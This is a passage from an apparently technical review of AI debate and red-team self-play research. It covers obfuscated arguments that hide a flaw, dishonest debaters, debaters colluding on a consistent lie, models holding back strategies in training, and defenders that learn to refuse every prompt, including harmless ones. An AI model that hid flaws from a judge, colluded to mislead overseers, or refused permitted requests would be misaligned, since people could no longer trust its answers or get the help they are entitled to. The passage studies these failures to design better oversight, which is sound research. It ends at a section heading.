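| Repeating a question so that the debate never ends | Choosing which claim to examine next costs a small part of the score |
| Claiming to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | The score rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins |

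The ambiguity trick appeared in a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the total displacement of ice and air does not change. The debater could switch between these two meanings of displacement depending on which step the opponent attacked. A copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate can't do this, because it doesn't know which step is under attack. People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed getting the answer from a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

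These rules help an honest debater show the judge a known flaw in the opponent's argument, but they don't help when the debater knows the conclusion is false and can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call an argument whose flaw is hidden in this way an obfuscated argument.

### How to build a flaw that nobody can find

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater then defends each in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Questioning a saved copy of the debater doesn't reveal the false claim,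 because the copy doesn't know which it is either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime. A dishonest one replies that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. To say which half is wrong, the honest debater would have to know where a factor lies, which is too hard to compute.

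They don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest side might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics debates worried them more. In one, about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She was confident that the water must squirt equally far from each, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one jet would go farther, and she could not find the mistake.

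A judge who distrusts every long argument in which each step matters would also distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments and had about 30 points in each before they were halfway through. An expert may find an argument's approach suspicious, but that feeling can come from years of practice and be impossible to justify to a layperson. The researchers believed they could build flawed arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied, but they had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws.

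### Which outcomes are equilibria

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check only one, which the opponent chooses. Both debaters know whether the conclusion is true, but if the argument has a flaw, neither knows where it is. The opponent then finds the flaw one time in a thousand. If half of all such arguments are sound, seeing one correct step raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50 per cent to 50.025 per cent.

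Consider a version in which Alice has to defend a claim or concede, and Bob attacks it. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. A lenient judge accepts any argument in which Bob has not exposed a flaw, and a strict judge rejects any argument too long to check in full. Alice's average payoffs are:

| What Alice does | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a true claim | 1 | −1 |
| Argues for a false claim | 0.998 | −1 |
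| Concedes | −1 | −1 |

With a lenient judge, Alice does best to argue for every claim, and Bob can do no better than pick a step at random. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the judge accepts false claims 99.9 per cent of the time. With a strict judge, Alice loses whatever she does, so neither debater can gain by changing strategy. This is also an equilibrium, and the only true claims the judge accepts are those with short proofs.

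So far the judge has followed a fixed rule. Suppose instead that the judge is a player rewarded for being right, and that Alice argues for every claim. The judge does best by being lenient unless the share of false claims exceeds a threshold slightly above half, in which case it does best by being strict. If 60 per cent of claims are true, for example, a lenient judge is right 60.04 per cent of the time, hardly better than accepting everything unread. The outcome the designer wants, in which Alice argues only for true claims and the judge accepts them, is not an equilibrium, because Alice would gain 1.998 by arguing for a false claim instead of conceding.

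A penalty for exposed flaws could change this, but it would have to be about 2,000 times as large as the reward for winning. It would also fall on honest debaters whenever the judge mistook a correct step for a flawed one. If the judge made this mistake once in a thousand checks, honest debaters would be penalised about half as often as dishonest ones, and with so large a penalty they would be no better off arguing for a true claim than conceding. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step to favour the honest side, and thought this requirement was probably too demanding.

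Honesty does better in the original game, where both debaters choose their answers. Suppose the true answer has a sound argument of 1,000 steps and the false answer has one with a single flaw. If nobody finds the flaw, the debate is a draw and the judge tosses a coin. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also describes the danger of such draws. An honest debater scores 0.001 on average against a liar, because it occasionally finds the flaw with its challenge. Two honest debaters score 0 each. A liar therefore gains 0.001 by becoming honest, whether its opponent is honest or lying, so lying is not an equilibrium.

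This advantage is tiny. If the judge prefers the false answer in just 50.1 per cent of draws, lying has the higher expected payoff and becomes the only equilibrium. Even with an impartial judge, the difference would be hard to detect in training, because each debate's payoff is 1 or −1 and estimating the average to within roughly 0.001 takes about a million debates.

The calculation also assumes that the honest side has an argument. In the water pipe debate, Barnes knew the answer but could not refute the case against it. If the honest debater has only an intuition and a lenient judge accepts the liar's unrefuted argument, lying does much better than honesty and is the only equilibrium.

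If the judge ignores both debaters' arguments because they are too long to check and tosses a coin, every answer has the same expected payoff, so any pair of answers is an equilibrium. If the judge instead favours whoever says that nobody can know, both debaters will say so every time. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it could defend the admission, and warned that debate would be useless if admitting ignorance always won.

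An argument is much easier to check if a few mistakes wouldn't change its conclusion. If a false conclusion required at least 50 faulty steps out of 1,000, about 60 random checks would find one 95 per cent of the time. Chen, Kalai and Xi prove in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that one untrusted prover is enough in such cases, without an opponent. The number of human judgements needed depends on the share of errors the argument can tolerate. They suggest building in that tolerance by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help when the answer depends on every step.

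### Judges who have made up their minds, and debaters who agree

A debate can also be uninformative when the arguments are short. Suppose the judge already believes a false answer, and a debater who tells the truth persuades the judge with probability *r*. If the true answer and this false one are the only two available, and *r* is below one half, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the false answer, even if the truth would sometimes persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying questions that people can't judge reliably.

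In the degenerate equilibrium, both debaters give the same false answer, so they agree just as they would if both told the truth. The designer therefore can't treat agreement as evidence that an answer is true without knowing whether a debater who broke a false agreement by telling the truth would have won.

Letting both debaters win can make false agreement more stable. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiments, debaters choose their own positions and the judge can declare that both win or both lose. If a shared win gives each debater the same reward as winning alone, neither gains by exposing an error that both have made. Irving and colleagues kept their game zero-sum because debaters rewarded together for seeming honest could collude on a consistent lie.

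### A model of when truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out what debaters would do if they knew everything but the judge had limited patience. In their main model, the world is a long list of facts, and the right answer, a number from 0 to 1, depends on some of them. Both debaters see all the facts and state an answer. They then take turns revealing facts, *N* each, and cannot lie about them. The judge updates a prior belief after each one. The payoffs are:

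- Payoff = distance of the opponent's answer from the judge's final belief − distance of one's own answer from it

Kovařík and Carey study debates in which two debaters who give the same answer both get 0. They call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer. They prove that this holds whenever the answer depends on at most *N* facts, since either debater can then reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on one more fact, the error can be as large as possible.

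Suppose the judge thinks each step of the 1,000-step argument is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, independently of the others. The judge's prior probability that all the steps are correct is then 36.8 per cent. Each debater can reveal ten facts. If there is a flaw, one debater reveals it and the correct answer wins. If there is no flaw, the honest debater can show only ten correct steps, which raises the judge's probability to 37.1 per cent. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 0.371, although the true answer is 1.

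The judge in this model doesn't consider why the debaters chose the facts they revealed. A more sophisticated judge would notice that nobody had pointed to a flaw and conclude that there was none. That inference is sound here because the debaters know every fact. With an obfuscated argument, the opponent's silence shows only that the opponent couldn't find a flaw.

Debate can also fail when the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of facts are true. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false, the judge's belief stays at one half until the last relevant fact appears. If neither debater can reveal all the facts alone, both answer one half. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising unlikely problems that each take the opponent at least one round to explain away.

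Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as replies from unrelated survey respondents. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence for its side, and there is only one equilibrium answer. Any remaining error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to present, and is small if the evidence left out on each side roughly balances.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping who speaks first changes the payoffs substantially, the debate is probably far from the truth. If the payoffs don't change, that is only weak evidence that the debate is close to the truth, since in the 1,000-step example the judge ends up at 37.1 per cent whoever goes first.

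### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE theorem assumes that an honest debater can do any amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption. For the problems its protocols cover, the honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem step by step would take, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people about only a small part of the work.

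The simplest version has three stages:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice loses if it is wrong and wins if it is right.

If the argument has 1,000 steps, Bob can predict what a person would say about each one, but the judge checks only one step. A flawed argument now always loses, so Alice's payoff from arguing for a false claim falls from 0.998 to −1. She can't use the RSA-2048 trick, because "there is no factor below X" is not a step that a person could check directly.

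People don't always give the same judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also provide a version of debate that uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with her figure. The debaters jointly generate the random numbers that decide how the argument continues, so Alice cannot pick a convenient result each time.

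The number of human judgements in this version grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements, but not with the length of the argument. If *K* is 5, shifting the probabilities of the individual judgements by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most five points. With the constants in the published protocol, a disputed human judgement needs about 20 million samples even when *K* is 1, although a practical version could probably use far fewer. The theorem also saves little work unless *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for an argument of 1,000 steps. An argument that one small error can overturn may have a much larger *K*.

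Both versions need an argument that the honest debater can write out and that a person could check in full, given enough time. Without one, an honest Alice has nothing to present when she is right. Bob can catch her when she is wrong only if he can recheck each step. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify with that power, which is much less than PSPACE.

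Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explain why this excludes many cases of interest. A model may solve a problem in 1,000 steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, while a person might need another 1,000 steps to check each shortcut. The full argument would then have a million steps. The debaters could instead have Alice write out only the 1,000 shortcuts, let Bob pick one, and expand that one into steps a person can check, for a total of about 2,000 steps. But this works only if Bob knows which shortcut is wrong, and Alice can bring back the obfuscated argument by choosing shortcuts whose answers neither of them knows.

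Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can really solve problems like the ones in her argument. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors lie, without her knowing it was a test. This works only if Bob can create problems that look like Alice's and whose answers he knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, where creating even one such problem is as hard as solving one. Prover-estimator debate avoids the need for test problems by having Bob assign probabilities to Alice's claims instead of finding the false one.

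## Prover-estimator debate as a remedy, and its first test

An obfuscated argument wins an ordinary debate because the opponent has to point to a flaw that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) moves that burden to the debater who made the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, and Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't do this reliably and gets almost no reward.

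The main theorem of the 2025 version was wrong because of how it defined stability, a condition on Alice's arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026 with a new definition and reward formula.

### How a debate runs

A debate has *d* rounds of splitting, numbered from *d* down to 1, and then a final round. The rewards depend on *r* = 1/ρ, where ρ measures how large an error in the main claim can result from small errors about the subclaims.

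1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability comes out yes or no, and Alice earns *r*ᵈ⁺¹ if it matches her answer.
2. In round *k*, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1). She then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones. Random draws with these probabilities produce an answer to every subclaim, and so a result for the claim, which is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.
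4. Alice earns *r*ᵏ × her call × (result − Bob's probability for the claim).
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the final round, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice earns her call × (judgement − Bob's probability). A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't adapt it to the way the debate has gone.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum. The splitting rounds test whether Bob's probabilities agree with one another, and only the final round compares them with human judgement.

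Suppose the claim is that at least three of four studies found that a drug works, and in fact all four did. There is one round of splitting, with one subclaim for each study. Here ρ is 2, so *r* is 0.5. If Alice answers truthfully and always calls the direction of Bob's error correctly, her average payoffs are:

| Bob's probabilities | Opening draw | Splitting round | Final round | Alice's total |
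|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the claim, 1 for each study | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 for the claim, 1 for each study | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.125 | −0.094 | 0.5 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 for the claim, 0.75 for each study | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Bob wants to keep Alice's total as low as possible, so he does best by being honest. If he denies the claim but tells the truth about the studies, Alice gains from the contradiction in the splitting round.

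Answering 0.5 to everything is a null strategy, and it is the worst of the four for Bob. He gains a little at first. If each study is a coin toss, the chance that at least three succeed is 31 per cent. That is below the 0.5 he gave the claim, so Alice loses by calling his 0.5 too low. But then a person checks one of the studies and finds that it reported an effect, and Alice gains 0.5.

In the last row, Bob tries to make his probabilities consistent. He says there is a 25 per cent chance that the first two studies both failed, a 25 per cent chance that the last two did, and that otherwise none did. The claim then holds exactly half the time, as he said, so Alice earns nothing in the splitting round, but his probability for each study is still off by 0.25. Because rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, Bob loses more later than he gains by misstating the main claim. He loses at least (*r*ᵈ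 − *r*ᵈ⁺¹)*e* overall against this Alice if his opening probability is off by *e*, which is 0.125 here.

### Why Bob doesn't need to find the flaw

Suppose Alice submits a four-part program and claims that no part has a bug. Both debaters know that exactly one part has a bug, but neither knows which.

Bob can give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part a probability of 0.75 by saying that exactly one part is faulty. Alice earns nothing from the opening draw, because it always comes out no, and nothing from the splitting round, because Bob's probabilities are consistent. If she picks a part in the final round and calls 0.75 too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, so her average is 0. Calling it too high also averages 0. She would have earned *r*² by admitting at the start that the program had a bug.

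Bob would do worse here if he gave each part a probability of 0.5. Alice could pick any part, call his probability too low, and gain 0.25 on average without knowing where the bug is. So his probabilities have to reflect everything Alice knows about the subclaims, but they don't have to reflect anything more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists for any strategy Alice might use. They start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If some simple test that consults Alice distinguishes his probabilities from the correct answers, averaged over many questions, they adjust his probabilities to reduce the difference and look for another test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left, and Alice can't predict the direction of his errors well enough to benefit.

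The procedure can't be run in practice, because each adjustment requires the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Bob's size also grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

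Bob also needs access to whatever Alice knows. If she had planted the bug herself, she would pick the faulty part, call 0.75 too high and gain 0.75. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary on the AI Alignment Forum. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. He agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

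### What the theorems guarantee

The two main results put a lower limit on what Alice earns by telling the truth and an upper limit on what she earns otherwise.

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly.

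In a debate like the one about the four studies, an Alice who is right 80 per cent of the time earns at most about 0.2, compared with 0.25 for an Alice who is always right. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an honest Alice can lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but the instability doesn't make lying worthwhile.

The equilibrium result assumes that Alice commits first and Bob responds, because the proof builds Bob around a fixed Alice. Suppose Alice can answer all the subclaims for 99 per cent of questions, and her arguments are stable for 99 per cent. Then in every equilibrium of this kind she answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly. The equilibrium can be approximate, as long as neither player can gain more than 0.01/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend approximating this order of play in training by updating Bob several times for each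 update to Alice.

They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. A payoff well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ shows that something has gone wrong. A high payoff is harder to interpret, since Alice earned her highest total in the table when Bob answered 0.5 to everything. The payoff is evidence of her accuracy only if Bob is playing close to his best response.

### Arguments that are stable and arguments that are not

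In the corrected definition, an argument has stability ρ if errors of at most *e* in the probabilities of the subclaims never cause an error of more than ρ*e* in the probability of the claim they support. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. This bound must hold for the worst combination of errors, including errors that occur together.

In the four-study example, at least two studies must be wrong to overturn the claim, and ρ is 2. If only three had found an effect, one mistake would be enough to overturn it, and ρ would be 3. When scientists combine many studies into a meta-analysis, they run a similar check by leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

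A chain in which every link must hold is much less stable. If a claim needs all four of its subclaims, Bob can put a small doubt on each one and the doubts add up, so ρ is 4. The difference grows with each round of splitting. After five rounds of splitting every claim into four, an argument has 1,024 parts:

| Rule for each claim | ρ | Wrong parts that could overturn the conclusion | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff |
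|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of its four subclaims must hold | 2 | 32 | 1/64 |
| All four subclaims must hold | 4 | 1 | 1/4,096 |

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, which is 32 for the first argument and 1,024 for the chain. An ordinary recursive debate in which Bob challenges subclaims at random would also need about 1,024 debates for the chain, so the new protocol has no advantage there.

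Mathematical proofs usually have this chain-like structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate only for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They don't know whether these two groups cover all the arguments that matter.

They also leave open whether a debate protocol needs stability at all. A protocol with a single prover does need some such condition. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that relies on outside judgements. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgements, the verifier has to check them all. A second debater might let the verifier avoid this, but only if that debater knows which answer is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same measure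 of stability, known mathematically as fractional block sensitivity, and proposes a protocol designed to be the best possible for each individual argument.

The 2025 version proposed making arguments stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If all four drug studies had used the same faulty data, they could all be wrong, and the vote would be stable but misleading. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works through this problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed as open. The corrected version drops the voting method.

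### Whether this solves the original problem

Beth Barnes, who ran the human debates in which obfuscated arguments first appeared, praised the theory but didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious the problem was. In her comments on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said the protocol doesn't solve the examples that originally worried her. The difficulty is ruling out obfuscated arguments without also ruling out long honest ones, and the protocol still rejects or barely rewards honest arguments that depend on every step.

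She saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest side in her own experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to determine whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when a full proof would be very long.

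Irving agreed with her and said that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation. His colleague Jacob Pfau proposed one in which the debaters can see a textbook proof and the judge can't. They debate whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would probably use. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

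Another commenter asked what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias, such as rating pleasant claims as more likely to be true. Irving answered that debate is a faster way to carry out a very large human evaluation. If the full evaluation would give the wrong answer, debate can't be expected to correct it.

### A safety case that depends on reaching equilibrium

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows how prover-estimator debate could support one. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

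In its summary of the sketch, UK AISI lists four claims that the developer would have to defend:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. The share of mistakes will not rise above that level during use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that share of mistakes.

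The theorem about equilibria supports the second claim if people judge the final subclaims well and the arguments are stable. The developer supports the third by continuing to run debates about the agent's answers and actions and retraining the agent on the results. The fourth depends on using the agent in a setting where a few wrong answers should do little damage.

The first claim has the weakest support. UK AISI divides it into three parts: that two models with realistic computing power could play the equilibrium, that training has converged, and that it has converged close to a global equilibrium. A proof could establish the first part, and a developer could check the second by seeing whether further training still brings gains.

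The third part of the sketch relies on the fact that a computer can efficiently find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a game between neural networks is too large for that. Training could stop at a point where no small change helps but a large one would, and the sketch includes no good evidence against this. The models might also hold back in training by never trying certain strategies.

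How close training must come to equilibrium depends on how stable the arguments are. The 95 per cent guarantee above requires that neither player could gain more than 0.00016 by changing strategy in the argument where three of four subclaims must hold, or more than 0.0000024 in the chain. By comparison, a single final round can be worth 1. Measuring differences that small would take an enormous number of debates. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

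### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended the claim that a given answer was correct and split that claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

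The prover and estimator began as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

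Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its distance from the starting model hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

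The results don't support the abstract's claim that the agents settled on "degenerate strategies", either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or reaching equilibria that convey no information. The prover barely moved from its starting point, so it hadn't converged on a way to exploit anything, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They also don't report checking for an equilibrium by freezing one model and training the other further. The prover had at most 20 updates in the main run, and its reward was noisy, so the simpler explanation is that it failed to learn.

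The Brier score explains the estimator's probabilities near 0.5 without any game, even though they look like a null strategy. An estimator that can't tell true subclaims from false ones gets its best score by always answering with the share of subclaims that are true. If half are true, it should always answer 0.5. An accuracy of 0.6 might not show skill either, since an estimator that called every subclaim true would reach it if 60 per cent were true. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true.

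This training setup also differs from the game in the theorem, where the estimator (Bob) loses exactly what the prover (Alice) gains, so a prover that spots his errors pushes him to correct them. In training, the estimator was instead scored against the judge's labels, which would have given it the same incentive even if the prover had made no calls. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the protocol's own rewards would make an estimator informative.

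Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how language models learn, which they describe as structural rather than a matter of scale. But they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and their experiments can't separate these explanations. They planned to compare the trained system with a model that answers directly and with an ordinary debate, but they report only a comparison with an untrained system.

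Guan and Hou did not test obfuscation. None of their debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and they didn't measure whether the prover was concealing one. They accept that the results don't refute the protocol, and propose getting the parts to work separately first. A developer would check that the judge's labels are reliable, train the estimator alone until its probabilities improve on new subclaims, and only then train the prover and estimator together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last. It might also help to follow the protocol's recommendation, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, to read the estimator's uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gives to the words "true" and "false", or from repeated samples. In Guan and Hou's untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and the scoring recorded these failures as a perfect Brier score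 of zero.

Later work returned to simpler forms of debate. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by sampling many answers and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and keeping those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's verdict alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the best critiques as well made no clear difference, perhaps because the questions were too easy or the selection too weak. Soundness in prover-estimator debate depends on an estimator that responds well to the prover, so a test of it would need a setting where training the second player matters. Arcadia Alignment lists, as one direction for its next experiments, protocols that split problems into simpler subclaims.

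## Defenders that refuse everything

Debate works poorly when the judge can't check the arguments. Checking is easier in a red-team game, since a classifier can usually detect bomb-making instructions in an answer. But a defender can be safe without understanding the prompt, just by refusing. Whether always refusing is an equilibrium depends on the reward for refusing and on which prompts the attacker sends.

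### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

Liu and colleagues call their game Self-RedTeam. In the version they analyse mathematically, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model gives the defender a score between −1 and 1. The attacker gets the negative of that score. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores at least 0. A refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

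Their theorem that an equilibrium defender answers every prompt safely covers even prompts the attacker never sends. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose an equilibrium defender would give an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then score −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender must be averaging −1.
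4. The defender could refuse everything and score 0 instead. It would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The guarantee therefore depends on the defender being able to refuse everything, and nothing in the proof prevents it from doing so.

The proof also assumes that the defender has one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas language models usually pick their answers partly at random. For such a defender, the same argument shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender answers a harmless question helpfully 90 per cent of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely 10 per cent of the time, scoring −1. Its average is 0.8, so an attacker that can hold the defender's score to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one. The unsafe answers can then persist in equilibrium.

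### Two defenders with the same score

La Malfa and colleagues work out when an always-refusing defender and an ideal one can each be part of an equilibrium. The always-refusing defender can be if no defender could average a score above 0 on the attacker's prompts. The ideal defender, which they call an oracle, gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. It can be part of an equilibrium if the attacker sends only malicious prompts, meaning those for which no safe answer scores above 0. Such an attacker also meets the first condition, so either defender can be in equilibrium with it.

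For example, suppose the attacker can ask for bomb instructions or a bread recipe, and a good recipe scores 1. The defender's average scores are:

| Defender | Only bomb requests | Half of each | Only bread requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker asks only about bombs, the first two defenders tie and neither can improve. The attacker can't improve either, because asking for bread would leave its payoff unchanged against the first defender and lower it by 1 against the second. Both pairs are therefore equilibria. Any pair in which the defender refuses every bomb request and answers some fraction of the bread requests is also an equilibrium.

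A player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and in this game that payoff is 0 whenever a malicious prompt exists. The two defenders therefore can't be extremes that earn the lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs, as La Malfa and colleagues describe them. They differ only in how they would treat prompts that the attacker doesn't send, which doesn't affect any payoff.

The attacker also has a reason to bring this situation about, because it loses 1 each time the defender answers a bread request well. As the attacker improves, it should stop asking for bread, and the defender then stops learning about harmless requests. A few harmless prompts would break the tie in favour of the ideal defender, but if one prompt in a hundred asks for bread, the ideal defender averages only 0.01 more than one that always refuses.

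### Making harmless prompts count

For actual training, Liu and colleagues replace the single score with the two rewards described earlier: one for harmless answers, and a refusal reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. If the defender gains or loses 1 on each, its totals are:

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
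| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker's payoff is again the negative of the defender's, so the attacker now benefits when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. If the defender always refuses, the attacker gets −2 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. An attacker free to send anything would therefore switch to harmless prompts, and the defender would gain by answering them, so always refusing is no longer an equilibrium. If the judge is accurate, an ideal defender gets 2 on every prompt, so every equilibrium defender must do the same. This guarantee is stronger than the original theorem's because it covers helpfulness as well as safety.

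However, the attacker has to rewrite a seed prompt, and it earns a further reward if the rewrite keeps the seed's intent, whether harmful or harmless. Suppose every seed were harmful. By turning one into a harmless prompt, the attacker would gain twice the refusal reward and lose twice the intent reward. If the intent reward were at least as large as the refusal reward, the attacker would have no reason to switch to harmless prompts, and always refusing would be an equilibrium again.

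Liu and colleagues therefore make half the seeds harmless. They took 26,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. One of their examples pairs a program that deletes government files with one that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites half the prompts of each kind, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. So even if the attacker turned every harmless seed it received into a harmful prompt, a quarter of the defender's prompts would still be harmless. The average rewards show what difference this makes:

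| Share of prompts that are harmless | Always refuses | Ideal | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Half | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The reward for keeping the seed's intent helps hold the share near half. An attacker tends to drift from that intent when the defender doesn't improve. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and the proportion of its rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60 per cent.

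The 2026 version of the paper argues that the safety theorem still applies to the game with these additions, because one can treat the extra requirements as limits on the strategies each player may use. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which this limit forbids. The proof can be repaired by having the defender switch to the ideal strategy instead, if that strategy is available.

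### When refusing pays again

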